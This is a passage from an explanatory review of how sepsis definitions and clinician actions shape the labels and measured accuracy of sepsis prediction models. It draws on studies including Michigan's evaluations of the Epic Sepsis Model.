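Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three of these rules to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The encounters took place between March and August 2024 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in and around Massachusetts. The team was testing the second Epic model, whose accuracy also varied with the definition.

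| | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event | SEP-1, computable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) | 2,366 (1.2%) |
| Of these, emergency visits without admission | 374 | 6 | 44 |
| Share who died in hospital | 14.2% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Events that set the onset time | Culture or antibiotics | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Two SIRS signs with organ dysfunction |
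| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 5.8 hours |

Almost two and a half times as many patients met Sepsis-3 as met SEP-1, so at least 3,466 of the 5,832 Sepsis-3 patients did not meet SEP-1. The difference is especially large among people who went home from the emergency department, because few of them received four days of antibiotics in the hospital.

The onset times are harder to compare because each median describes a different group of patients. This team also dated the onset of Sepsis-3 by when a clinician took a culture or gave an antibiotic. If the clinician acts two hours later, the recorded onset moves two hours later too, even though the infection is the same. An alert at a fixed time then gains two hours of lead time only because the clinician acted later.

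Chaganti and colleagues measured how many patients met both the Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event definitions, using the records of 96,992 adults admitted to hospital through an emergency department. Of these, 10,175 met Sepsis-3, 6,704 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and 5,308 met both. The patients who met both made up 52 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, 79 percent of Adult Sepsis Events, and 46 percent of all patients who met at least one definition.

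The researchers found that chronic kidney and liver disease, clotting disorders and bleeding were more common among patients who met only Sepsis-3. All of these can raise the organ-failure score without any infection. Assuming a starting score of zero makes this worse, because a patient whose kidneys have worked poorly for years can seem to have lost kidney function that day.

The rules also differed in how they handled short courses of antibiotics. Among 23,806 patients who received antibiotics for less than four days, 8,335 had a culture close enough in time to count as a suspected infection under Sepsis-3 but not under the Adult Sepsis Event. Some of their doctors presumably stopped the drug because they had ruled out an infection, so a longer course is better evidence of one. Requiring a longer course also means that a decision on the third day can determine the label for the first day.

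Another 11,645 patients did not meet the Sepsis-3 definition but had a billing code for sepsis or a positive culture. Neither proves sepsis, and a billing code is weaker evidence than a culture, but this group is larger than the group labeled positive. Chaganti and colleagues excluded these patients when they trained their Sepsis-3 model because it was unclear whether "no sepsis" was the correct label for them. A developer who labels everyone outside Sepsis-3 as negative assumes, without checking, that these patients did not have sepsis.

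### Definitions still in motion

*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the first update of the organ-failure score in about 30 years, based on expert opinion and data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. The new version changes the cut-offs and accepts substitute measurements when the usual ones are unavailable. It also gives points for newer drugs and devices that support failing organs, so the score still depends on treatment decisions and now counts more treatments.

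SOFA-2 predicts death slightly better than the original SOFA score. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites an AUROC of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for SOFA, and adds that earlier reports had not shown how individual patients' scores change between versions. These changes matter more for a sepsis label than the small gain in accuracy, because a single point can move a patient across the two-point threshold. Adult studies published in 2026 still use Sepsis-3 with the original score. If researchers adopt SOFA-2, some past patients will gain or lose a sepsis label even though their records stay the same.

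Dutta and colleagues note that a revised version of the Adult Sepsis Event is also under consideration, and that the existing version is the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital deaths. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) announces in *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) that the new guideline adopts a separate, data-driven definition for children.

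### Clinicians judging the same case

Disagreement between rules would be less troubling if doctors agreed with one another, because developers could then choose the rule closest to the doctors' view. To test whether doctors agree, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) wrote five short case descriptions of patients with suspected or confirmed infection and failing organs. Ninety-four physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, classified each patient as having SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock or none of these. The researchers' conclusion is the paper's title, *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*.

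One of the patients had pneumonia, heart failure, respiratory failure and shock. Forty-eight of the physicians, about half, did not diagnose severe sepsis or septic shock. Twenty-three thought the patient had no infection, sixteen accepted the infection but blamed something else for the organ failure, and nine gave no explanation. One of the 48 wrote that the case "sounds like cardiogenic shock", meaning shock caused by the heart failing to pump enough blood. The physicians had identical information, so gaps in the record cannot explain their disagreement. Many disagreed about what caused the organ failure, and cause is the one part of the Sepsis-3 definition that its computable rule leaves out.

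The study's five written cases cannot show how often doctors disagree on a ward, where many patients are plainly septic or plainly not. The physicians also could not examine the patient, order another test or wait an hour to see what happened. The answer sheet used the older terms, so some of the disagreement may be about where "severe sepsis" starts. Doctors can also disagree about a diagnosis but agree on treatment. The sixteen who saw an infection but blamed the organ failure on something else would probably still have given antibiotics for the pneumonia.

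In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians at three medical centers when they would start antibiotics, using descriptions of eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started 7.0 hours before the onset time assigned by Sepsis-3 (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset three hours in advance would therefore have alerted them, on average, about four hours after they wanted to start treatment. Weissman and colleagues argue that alerts based on Sepsis-3 could delay care if clinicians waited for them before treating.

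The meaning of the seven hours depends on how the rule defines the time of onset. If onset is the time of the first culture or antibiotic, as in the study by Dutta and colleagues, the survey's respondents wanted to act well before the doctors who treated these patients did. If it is instead when the organ-failure score rises far enough, the treating doctors may have acted just as early as the respondents wanted to, and the result mainly shows that organ failure comes late.

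The gap seems smaller on real wards. At Michigan, under a different definition, the median time between the antibiotic order and the formal criteria being met was 55 minutes. A median from thousands of stays is not directly comparable with an average from eight cases, but respondents would be expected to recommend antibiotics sooner in a survey, where no real patient can suffer side effects and no other patients are waiting. All eight survey patients also had sepsis, so the survey cannot show how many similar patients without sepsis would receive antibiotics needlessly if doctors always acted so early. Adding respondents would make the average for these eight patients more precise but would not make the patients more typical.

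The survey gives good reason to doubt that Sepsis-3 onset marks the moment when a doctor needs a warning. Weissman and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes that match decisions at the bedside. Developers can also have experts judge real patients. In *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis*, Schamoni, Hagmann and Riezler (2022) used expert severity scores from 0 to 4. These labels avoid the fixed rule but still record human judgment.

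### Whether predicting death is enough

Some readers will conclude from this evidence that sepsis is too contested to be a prediction target. If two accepted rules share fewer than half their patients, and specialists split evenly on a written case, it may be impossible to distinguish a model's errors from errors in its label.

Singer's task force instead judged its criteria by whether they identified patients who were likely to die. Criteria can meet this standard even if doctors disagree about individual cases. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, those with a SOFA score of two or more had an overall risk of death of about 10 percent. The task force compared this with 8.1 percent for a major type of heart attack, which is widely regarded as life-threatening. Patients with a score of two or more were 2 to 25 times as likely to die as those with lower scores, depending on their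 baseline risk.

Seymour and colleagues found 148,907 encounters with a suspected infection among 1.3 million at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania, then checked their results in four other data sets. In intensive care, SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.64 for SIRS. Outside intensive care, where 89 percent of the suspected infections began, SOFA's advantage was much smaller (0.79 against 0.76).

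These results are evidence against the claim that the criteria are arbitrary. They give much less support for using the criteria as a label for early warning, because the analysis covered the wrong patients for that purpose. Everyone included from the American hospital records had already had a culture and an antibiotic. The analysis tested whether SOFA separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients among those whom doctors suspected of having an infection, but it could not test whether doctors suspected the right people. One German hospital was an exception, because research staff there screened patients in person for infections caught in hospital, but it contributed only 1,186 cases. Singer and colleagues state that defining infection was outside their task. The share of encounters with a suspected infection ranged from 11 percent in the Pennsylvania hospitals to 17 percent at Kaiser Permanente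 and 23 percent in hospitals for military veterans. Differences between the patients must explain some of that range, and differences between the doctors could explain some too.

The analysis also did not test the timing of sepsis. Seymour and colleagues took the highest score from a 72-hour window because organs can fail before, during or after clinicians recognize an infection, and because hospitals record these changes differently. That is reasonable for deciding who had sepsis during a stay, but it does little to show whether sepsis began at 11:15 or at 15:00, and the value of an alert depends on that difference.

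How well a definition predicts death cannot settle which one to use either. Patients who meet SEP-1 have the highest death rate in Dutta's table, although SEP-1 relies on the SIRS signs that Singer's task force unanimously considered unhelpful. A stricter definition can have a higher death rate just because it leaves out milder cases, including patients who survived because of early treatment, and early warnings are meant to increase the number of those patients.

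## Experiments that change the label or the inputs

If a label contains clinicians' decisions, a model's score should change when researchers rewrite the labelling rule, or when they add or remove traces of those decisions in the inputs. Several teams have tried one or the other on a single set of hospital records. Some of the effects were large, but few of the experiments changed only one thing at a time.

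### Rebuilding the rule

Hagmann and colleagues designed a test of whether a model has learned something about patients or has only reconstructed the rule behind its labels. The test uses a generalized additive model, which makes a prediction by adding up one curve for each input. A researcher can plot each curve to see how the prediction depends on that input, such as bilirubin. The model's fit ranges from 0 percent, when it does no better than always predicting the average, to 100 percent, when it reproduces the label perfectly.

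The researchers first look for the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the label almost perfectly. They then add other inputs that correlate with the label and check whether the curves for the added inputs are flat. The added inputs can still contribute if the first set is only a good predictor of the label, but not if a rule computed the label from that set.

Hagmann and colleagues applied the test to records of 620 patients in the Mannheim intensive care unit.

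| Label | Inputs that define it | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver part of the organ-failure score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney part of the organ-failure score | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection (antibiotics and a blood culture) | 6% | 98% |

In the last row, a single yes-or-no entry about what doctors had done reproduced the sepsis label almost completely. Without it, the model had a fit of only 6 percent using the five other inputs, which were the organ-failure score, white blood cells, sodium, cardiac output and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation).

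The contrast is so large partly because nearly all the observations with a suspected infection also met the organ-failure condition, so the label recorded little more than the doctors' suspicion. The organ-failure score would matter more on an ordinary ward. The 6 percent also comes from a simple model that used five of 43 possible inputs, and a more complex model might have predicted the doctors' suspicion better from the patients' physical state.

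The same test works on a model whose inner workings are unknown, because it needs only the inputs and the predictions. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on all 43 inputs to predict the liver score, and it was right 97 percent of the time on new data. A curve for bilirubin alone reproduced 99 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. When the researchers hid bilirubin from the trained network by setting it to its average value, it predicted a score of zero 99.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 76.3 percent, about the accuracy of always predicting zero. A network trained without bilirubin did no better, at 76 percent.

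Doctors use bilirubin to judge the liver, so a model may use it too. The problem comes only from using the same measurement to make the label. Hagmann and colleagues suggest taking the labels from another source, or training a model to forecast the measurements and then applying the rule to the forecasts. Forecasting would work for organ failure but would help less with suspected infection, because the model would have to forecast whether a doctor will order a culture.

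These experiments predicted a label from measurements taken at the same time, whereas an early warning system has to predict a later label. Hagmann and colleagues expect the same problem there, because a patient's measurements change slowly and researchers often fill gaps by repeating the last known value, but they did not test this. Some of the information that carries over would also be useful, since a creatinine level that is high and rising at noon is a real warning about the kidneys that evening.

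### Physicians' answers as labels

Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) had already tried the other remedy at the same hospital, taking their labels from a separate source. For *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, senior intensive care physicians filled in a questionnaire on a tablet for every patient, every day, starting at about 14:00. They chose between septic shock, severe sepsis, sepsis, SIRS and none of these, and were told to use their own judgment and not to apply the guidelines strictly. After about a year the researchers had labels for 620 patients, 200 of whom had developed sepsis on or after their second day in the unit.

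The researchers also labelled these patients with the Sepsis-3 rule and compared the two sets of labels day by day. Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of labels therefore often identified different patients, or the same patients on different days.

The physicians agreed with one another far better. When a second physician also rated 127 of the patients, agreement on sepsis or no sepsis was 0.94 on a similar scale. Specialists in the survey by Rhee and colleagues split evenly over a written case, but Rhee's team wrote difficult cases for physicians from many places. In Mannheim, three colleagues who shared a unit and its habits rated every patient on it, and many of those patients were probably easy to classify. The 0.94 shows that the label is repeatable within one unit, but not that it is correct, because colleagues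 can make the same mistakes.

The models received measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results, along with age and sex, and some versions also received patients' existing illnesses. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.84 four hours before the recorded onset of sepsis, 0.81 to 0.82 at 12 hours, and 0.65 to 0.67 at 24 hours. Schamoni and colleagues point out that other teams had reported about 0.83 with rule-based labels and much more data, but those teams studied other hospitals, and one of them was predicting septic shock. Nobody trained the same model on both sets of labels for the Mannheim patients, so it is unclear how changing the label affected the score.

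The weights of the simpler model are more informative. A high platelet count raised the predicted risk, and a high creatinine level lowered it. The organ-failure score gives points for low platelets and high creatinine, so a model trained to reproduce it would be unlikely to learn these weights. The researchers suggest biological reasons for them, including evidence that platelets can intensify the body's response to bacteria.

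The creatinine result may have a simpler explanation. Physicians know which patients have had poor kidney function for years and may not count it as sepsis, while a rule that assumes kidney function was previously normal does. The weights are also hard to interpret individually because the model received a second input calculated from creatinine.

The questionnaire removes the circular rule, but the label is now entirely a clinician's judgment. One clear advantage over counting orders is that a doctor who takes a culture as a precaution can still record that the patient probably does not have sepsis. But a patient whose sepsis nobody recognizes still gets a negative label. The timing is also coarse. A doctor who starts antibiotics at 8 p.m. might not report sepsis until 2 p.m. the next day, and an alert four hours before that report would come 14 hours after treatment began.

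### Tests that nobody ordered

Much research on sepsis prediction uses MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Studies differ in how many of these patients they count as having sepsis. *MGP-AttTCN* (Rosnati and Fortuin, 2019) cites one study that found 17,898 septic patients and another that found 2,577.

Rosnati and Fortuin raised the number of patients labeled septic from 1,797 to 7,936 by changing how they handled missing measurements in the organ-failure score. Staff often have not taken every measurement the score needs. An earlier team had left the total blank whenever a part was missing, so a patient could not count as septic until every part was available. Rosnati and Fortuin counted a missing part as normal, which a clinician told them was standard practice.

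The earlier label therefore depended on how thoroughly staff had tested each patient. A patient with severe liver failure and few other measurements would not have counted as septic until wider deterioration led staff to measure everything else. Under the new rule, sepsis begins with the liver failure.

The new labels were harder for the models to predict. Five hours before onset, Rosnati and Fortuin's model had an AUROC of 0.660 and the earlier team's model 0.635. Their reconstruction of InSight, a commercial model, scored 0.490, no better than guessing. Rosnati and Fortuin argue that the added patients are those whom doctors did not yet suspect of having sepsis, and that earlier work had made the problem look easier than it is.

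This fits the theory but cannot confirm it, because the new rule changed which patients were in the test as well as their labels. The added patients may have been less ill, or may not have had sepsis at all. Many of them also became septic soon after arriving, which leaves a model little earlier data from which to predict it. With the new labels, the median onset was 3.4 hours after admission. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) conclude in their review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, that such effects are hard to separate. A broader definition provides more cases to learn from, but those cases may be milder and harder to distinguish from other patients in intensive care.

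### Moving the onset

*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) used the same database to study a different choice, the time at which sepsis begins. Sepsis-3 does not specify this time. Some researchers use the rise in the organ-failure score, others use the first culture or antibiotic, and others use whichever comes earlier. For the invented hip patient, these definitions put the onset at 15:00, 11:15 and 11:15.

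The team trained three kinds of model on each version: boosted decision trees, a neural network that processes sequences, and a modified version of the Cox model, a standard statistical tool for predicting when an event will happen. The inputs were vital signs, laboratory results, and demographic and admission details. Each model gave an hourly score for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. The table shows the AUROC for each combination. The figures in brackets are from a second analysis, explained below.

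| Model | Onset at organ failure | Onset at culture or antibiotic | Onset at the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.832 (0.832) | 0.869 (0.851) | 0.829 (0.829) |
| Neural network | 0.805 (0.796) | 0.856 (0.805) | 0.793 (0.793) |
| Cox model | 0.799 (0.785) | 0.844 (0.795) | 0.780 (0.780) |

All three models scored highest when a clinician's action set the onset. With that label, the weakest model scored 0.844, higher than the strongest model scored when the earlier event set the onset. A reader who saw these two results in separate papers could easily conclude that the weaker model was better.

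The second analysis shows that much of this difference came from which patients were excluded, so the difference does not prove that models detect a doctor's suspicion more easily than a patient's decline. The researchers had left out patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and each version of the onset removed different patients. The version with the earliest onset removed the most, and patients who become septic soon after arrival seem to be easier to predict. When Cohen and colleagues applied that version's exclusions to all three, the advantage of the clinician's action over the earlier event shrank from 0.040 to 0.022 for the boosted trees, from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model.

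A gap of one or two hundredths remains in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence because the margins of error on the original scores were about one hundredth either way. The comparison also tests only timing, because every septic patient in all three versions had received a culture and antibiotics.

When the team broadened the rule to accept cultures of other body fluids as well as blood, all nine scores fell, by between 0.013 and 0.037. Doctors tend to take blood cultures when they fear a serious infection, so the broader rule may have included more doubtful cases. Changing the number of hours in which the organ-failure score had to rise altered the number of patients considerably but hardly affected the models' scores. There is no obvious way to know in advance which arbitrary choices in the label will affect a model's score.

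Comparisons between published studies are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (2026), a review, found higher average accuracy with labels from billing codes than with Sepsis-3 labels. It plausibly attributes the difference to billing codes being closer to what clinicians later confirmed, but the studies also differed in their patients and methods. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring one model against different labels on the same hospital encounters. The model did better on Sepsis-3 than on SEP-1 or the Adult Sepsis Event. They set Sepsis-3 onset at the time of a culture or antibiotic, which was also the easiest kind of onset to predict in Boston.

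### The PhysioNet label

Many developers don't make these choices themselves, because they download a data set that is already labeled. A popular one comes from a 2019 competition run by the conference Computing in Cardiology and PhysioNet, a public archive of medical data. The public part covers 40,336 intensive care patients, with one row of data for each hour.

The competition's rule requires a culture and an antibiotic close together in time, and the antibiotics must continue for at least 72 hours. The organ-failure score must also rise by two points between 24 hours before the first of these actions and 12 hours after it. Onset is the suspicion of infection or the rise in the score, whichever comes first. The organizers then made the label start earlier, so a septic patient's rows are positive from six hours before onset until the end of the record.

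Suppose the hip patient had been in intensive care and had stayed on antibiotics for three days. His onset would have been 11:15, when the doctor ordered the cultures, so his label would have been positive from 05:15. At 08:00 his temperature, pulse and blood pressure were normal and nobody was worried about him, but a model would have had to flag him to be correct. If the doctor had waited until 16:00, the onset would have been the organ failure at 15:00, and the label would have been negative until 09:00. If no doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, every hour would have been negative.

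Using the earlier of two events limits how much a slow doctor can delay the label, so it is better than using the clinician's action alone. But a patient still can't get a positive label without a doctor's suspicion. Moving the label six hours earlier turns the task into predicting that suspicion or the organ failure that accompanies it.

The data have no column for orders or prescriptions, but they include 26 laboratory measurements, most of which stay blank until somebody orders the test. Because the label remains positive after onset, the training data also include hours in which doctors are already investigating the patient and test results are filling the blank columns. A model can predict the label correctly in those hours from the number of tests a patient has had. The competition's scoring system reduced the incentive to do this by rewarding early detection and penalizing late alarms,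 but studies that use the data with an ordinary measure such as accuracy lack that safeguard.

This label was still in use in 2026, when *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of neural network on it. The best network found 75 percent of the positive cases, and its other reported figures imply that about one in three of its positive predictions was right. Its lead over the other advanced networks was modest. The researchers also tested models on an intensive care unit held back from training. This is a reasonable check on whether a model works for other patients, but it could not expose a fault in the labelling rule, because the same rule was used for both units. The researchers describe their work as a benchmark, not as clinical validation.

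A model that relies on local testing habits should do worse in a hospital with different habits. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on a newer version of the Boston database and applied to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. For each measurement, the network also received a yes-or-no input showing whether the value was missing. The researchers included these inputs to improve performance and acknowledged that they can encode a particular hospital's practices. The network's AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin.

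Testing habits may explain part of the fall, but the label changed too. The Berlin data had no record of cultures, so Do and colleagues inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The patients and the health system also differed. Retraining the network without the missing-value inputs and comparing the fall between the two cities would help show how much testing habits mattered.

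Converting irregular records into hourly rows can also cause problems. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to study models that learn from recorded decisions how to treat patients. Researchers commonly fit clinicians' irregularly timed decisions to a fixed schedule. Models trained on this data adapted poorly when decisions came at unpredictable times. Standard tests on past records could not detect the weakness if researchers had processed those records in the same way.

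### Orders without results

The experiments on inputs measure how much a model can learn from clinicians' behavior alone. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. They found that for 233 of 272 types of laboratory test (86 percent), having the test was related to being alive three years later, whatever the result. For 174 tests, they also compared how accurately survival was predicted by the result and by the timing of the order, meaning the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors repeated the test. Timing was more accurate for 118 of them (68 percent).

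Survival is a useful outcome here because its definition doesn't include orders for blood tests. The orders could only predict survival by carrying information about how ill the patients were or what kind of care they were receiving. The same reasoning applies to the experiment by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, whose models predicted death in hospital without seeing any test results and came within 0.06 of a published model's AUROC. These two studies are the best evidence that clinicians' actions contain a strong signal. By contrast, the models that predicted death from billing codes show the effect of information that arrives too late.

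Neither study was about sepsis, and predicting three-year survival is very different from predicting sepsis in the next few hours. The signal should be stronger for a sepsis label, because the orders are related to the illness and also help define the label.

In the emergency department records that Prasad and colleagues published, 71 percent of the sepsis patients in the training group had a lactate test within an hour of arrival, 20 percent within one to three hours, 8 percent later and 1 percent never. For the patients without sepsis, the figures were 30, 13, 6 and 51 percent. By a rough calculation from these figures, ranking the patients by how soon they had the test, and ignoring its result, gives an AUROC of about 0.78.

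Prasad and colleagues also built a model that excluded anything a doctor had ordered. It used nine facts available for almost every patient on arrival, including age, temperature, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level. Its AUROC on the same training group was also 0.78, so the time at which a doctor sent one blood sample separated the two groups about as well as the nine facts combined. The timing of the sample would be useless as a warning, though, because it is not known until the doctor has acted.

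The two scores are equal only for this group, to which the researchers had added patients with low blood pressure who received antibiotics. Many of the patients without sepsis had therefore already worried a doctor, which probably makes the timing of lactate tests less distinctive than in an ordinary emergency department. The vital signs were also less distinctive than usual, and the model that used them tended to do better on randomly chosen patients.

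Excluding doctors' orders lowers a model's performance. The model scored 0.77 on new patients, while another team had reported 0.93 to 0.97 for a model that used test results and replaced missing ones with −9,999. Doctors' suspicion of sepsis can explain only part of that gap, because the test results themselves are informative and the teams studied different patients.

Prasad and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by adding three yes-or-no questions that staff could answer after the first interview, plus one input for whether the patient had a major long-term illness. This raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.83, and the improvement largely held up in later patients at four hospitals. A larger model with 24 inputs did no better, at 0.82. The answers came from reviewers who had seen only the arrival note and the patient's initial account of the illness. A nurse's observations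 can evidently help a model before any doctor suspects sepsis. But the model still flagged a third of the patients without sepsis at a threshold low enough to catch 79 percent of cases. The label still required a culture and several days of antibiotics, so finding a patient whom everyone had missed could not count as a success for the model.

### From experimental models to a product

These experiments show that clinicians' actions can account for a large part of a model's score. They also show that some apparent effects of the label come from a change in which patients are in the test. Nearly all of these are research models, so the results cannot show how much a product in daily use depends on clinicians' actions. The first Epic model could depend on them because it used antibiotics as an input. How much this mattered would depend on the weight of that input, the threshold each hospital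 chose, and how often the score crossed that threshold before a doctor acted.

A hospital could investigate this without the vendor's code by applying the test from Mannheim to the product's scores and seeing how closely orders and prescriptions alone reproduce them. A nearly perfect fit would mean that the scores mostly reflected what the staff were already doing. A moderate fit would be ambiguous, because sicker patients get more tests, so even a model that detected only illness would produce scores that correlate with the orders. A more direct method is to discard every prediction made after the recognition time and calculate the AUROC from the rest.

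## Retrospective tests of the first Epic Sepsis Model

Researchers at the University of Michigan applied this method to Epic's first sepsis model. When they discarded every score after a clinician's first order, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This is the most direct evidence that a sepsis model in daily use depended on doctors' suspicion, but other factors caused part of the fall.

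### A model trained on bills

Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021 the model had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. More than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025 by Epic's count, which Wong and colleagues report.

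The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so the model relies less on chance patterns. The inputs include age and other demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures, and medications, including antibiotics.

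In a model of this form, a new antibiotic entry multiplies the odds of sepsis by the same factor for every patient, whatever their temperature or blood pressure. The factor does not have to be large to matter, because the score is the estimated probability in percent and the usual threshold is only 6. A patient with a score of 4 has odds of 4 to 96, and raising those odds by slightly more than half brings the score to 6. The invented hip patient's score rose from 5 to 7 at noon, which corresponds to a 43 percent increase in the odds.

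Epic took the model's training label from billing codes for sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the first independent test, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Clinicians' decisions therefore affected which patients counted as septic and the onset time they were assigned, and Singh pointed out that clinicians miss some cases. Billing habits also distorted the label, and a critic quoted by MedCity News (2021) described the model as "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis".

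Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an early study co-written by an Epic employee, found an AUROC of 0.73 across 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. The simpler warning score that the hospitals already used had an AUROC of 0.62. With a threshold of 5, the model flagged 66 percent of the patients with sepsis, and 44 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

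These results depended on the label, which was again a billing code. Billing codes don't record when sepsis began, so there was no way to determine whether a high score came too late. Sepsis was also unusually common by this measure, at 18 percent of stays. At 7 percent, the rate in the later Michigan test, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 21 percent instead of 44.

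Bennett and colleagues also measured timing against the patient's first lactate sample, and the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff had drawn it. They cautioned that the model did not run in the emergency department, and its first score came a median of seven hours after admission. The delay may therefore reflect where the hospitals ran the model as much as what it detected. Epic later cited this study in the model's defense, although the alerts in it usually came after someone had already ordered a test associated with sepsis.

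### The first independent test

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted 2,552 cases of sepsis, about 7 percent. A case had to meet either the CDC's surveillance criteria or a combination of a billing code, two signs of inflammation and a failing organ, so a billing code could contribute to the label but was not enough by itself.

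The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. It alerted on 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, and missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. If they had reassessed patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

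The team also checked whether the model found patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly, meaning with antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 183 such patients, or 7 percent of all patients with sepsis. News reports often described the 7 percent incorrectly as a share of the patients whom clinicians missed.

The model caught a higher share of the patients who were treated late or not at all, about 21 percent. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60 percent of the 1,709 patients the model missed received antibiotics in time, which leaves about 684 who did not. Adding the 183 whom the model caught gives a total of roughly 867.

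| Antibiotics | Patients with sepsis | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | about 1,685 | 660 | 39% |
| Late or never | about 867 | 183 | 21% |

The model was almost twice as likely to flag a patient whom clinicians treated promptly as one whom they did not. This could be because the model detects clinicians' suspicion, or because some cases of sepsis are easier for both doctors and models to detect. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, nearly four in five of the model's correct alerts were for patients who received antibiotics in time.

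### Epic's reply and the dispute over onset

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold without the tuning a hospital should do before turning the model on. In the statement quoted by Jercich, the company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic also said the 183 patients "otherwise might have been missed", and denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals can see its full formula and inputs.

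The objection about thresholds has some merit, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended and already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The objection also doesn't affect the AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The hospital would have had about 38 flagged stays for each of the 183 patients, and the records do not show that an alert would have led anyone to treat these patients sooner.

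Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures could come from the definition of sepsis. Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and that a definition based only on billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic's patients also came from other hospitals and earlier years, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the definition, the timing or the patients.

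Kamran and colleagues, who worked at the university, describe the test behind the lower figure, 0.63, as keeping every score up to the formal onset of sepsis. Some of those scores came after treatment had started, so 0.63 could still overstate the model's performance. The university's account is therefore not quite right in attributing the lower figure to removing alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

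Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the time of the clinician's first action. This action usually comes before the patient meets the formal criteria, so if an evaluator discards all scores after onset, Epic's definition makes the test stricter than the formal criteria would. The definition causes a problem in training, because the model learns what a record looks like as doctors begin to act.

### Stopping the clock at the first order

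Kamran and colleagues applied the stricter rule in 2024. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9 percent) involved sepsis. These dates cover the entire period of the earlier Michigan study, so the two studies' similar results do not independently confirm each other.

A stay counted as septic if it met the CDC's criteria or a version of Medicare's SEP-1 definition. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, and they repeated the analysis with three different cutoffs. The strictest cutoff was when the patient met the sepsis criteria or a clinician ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, whichever came first.

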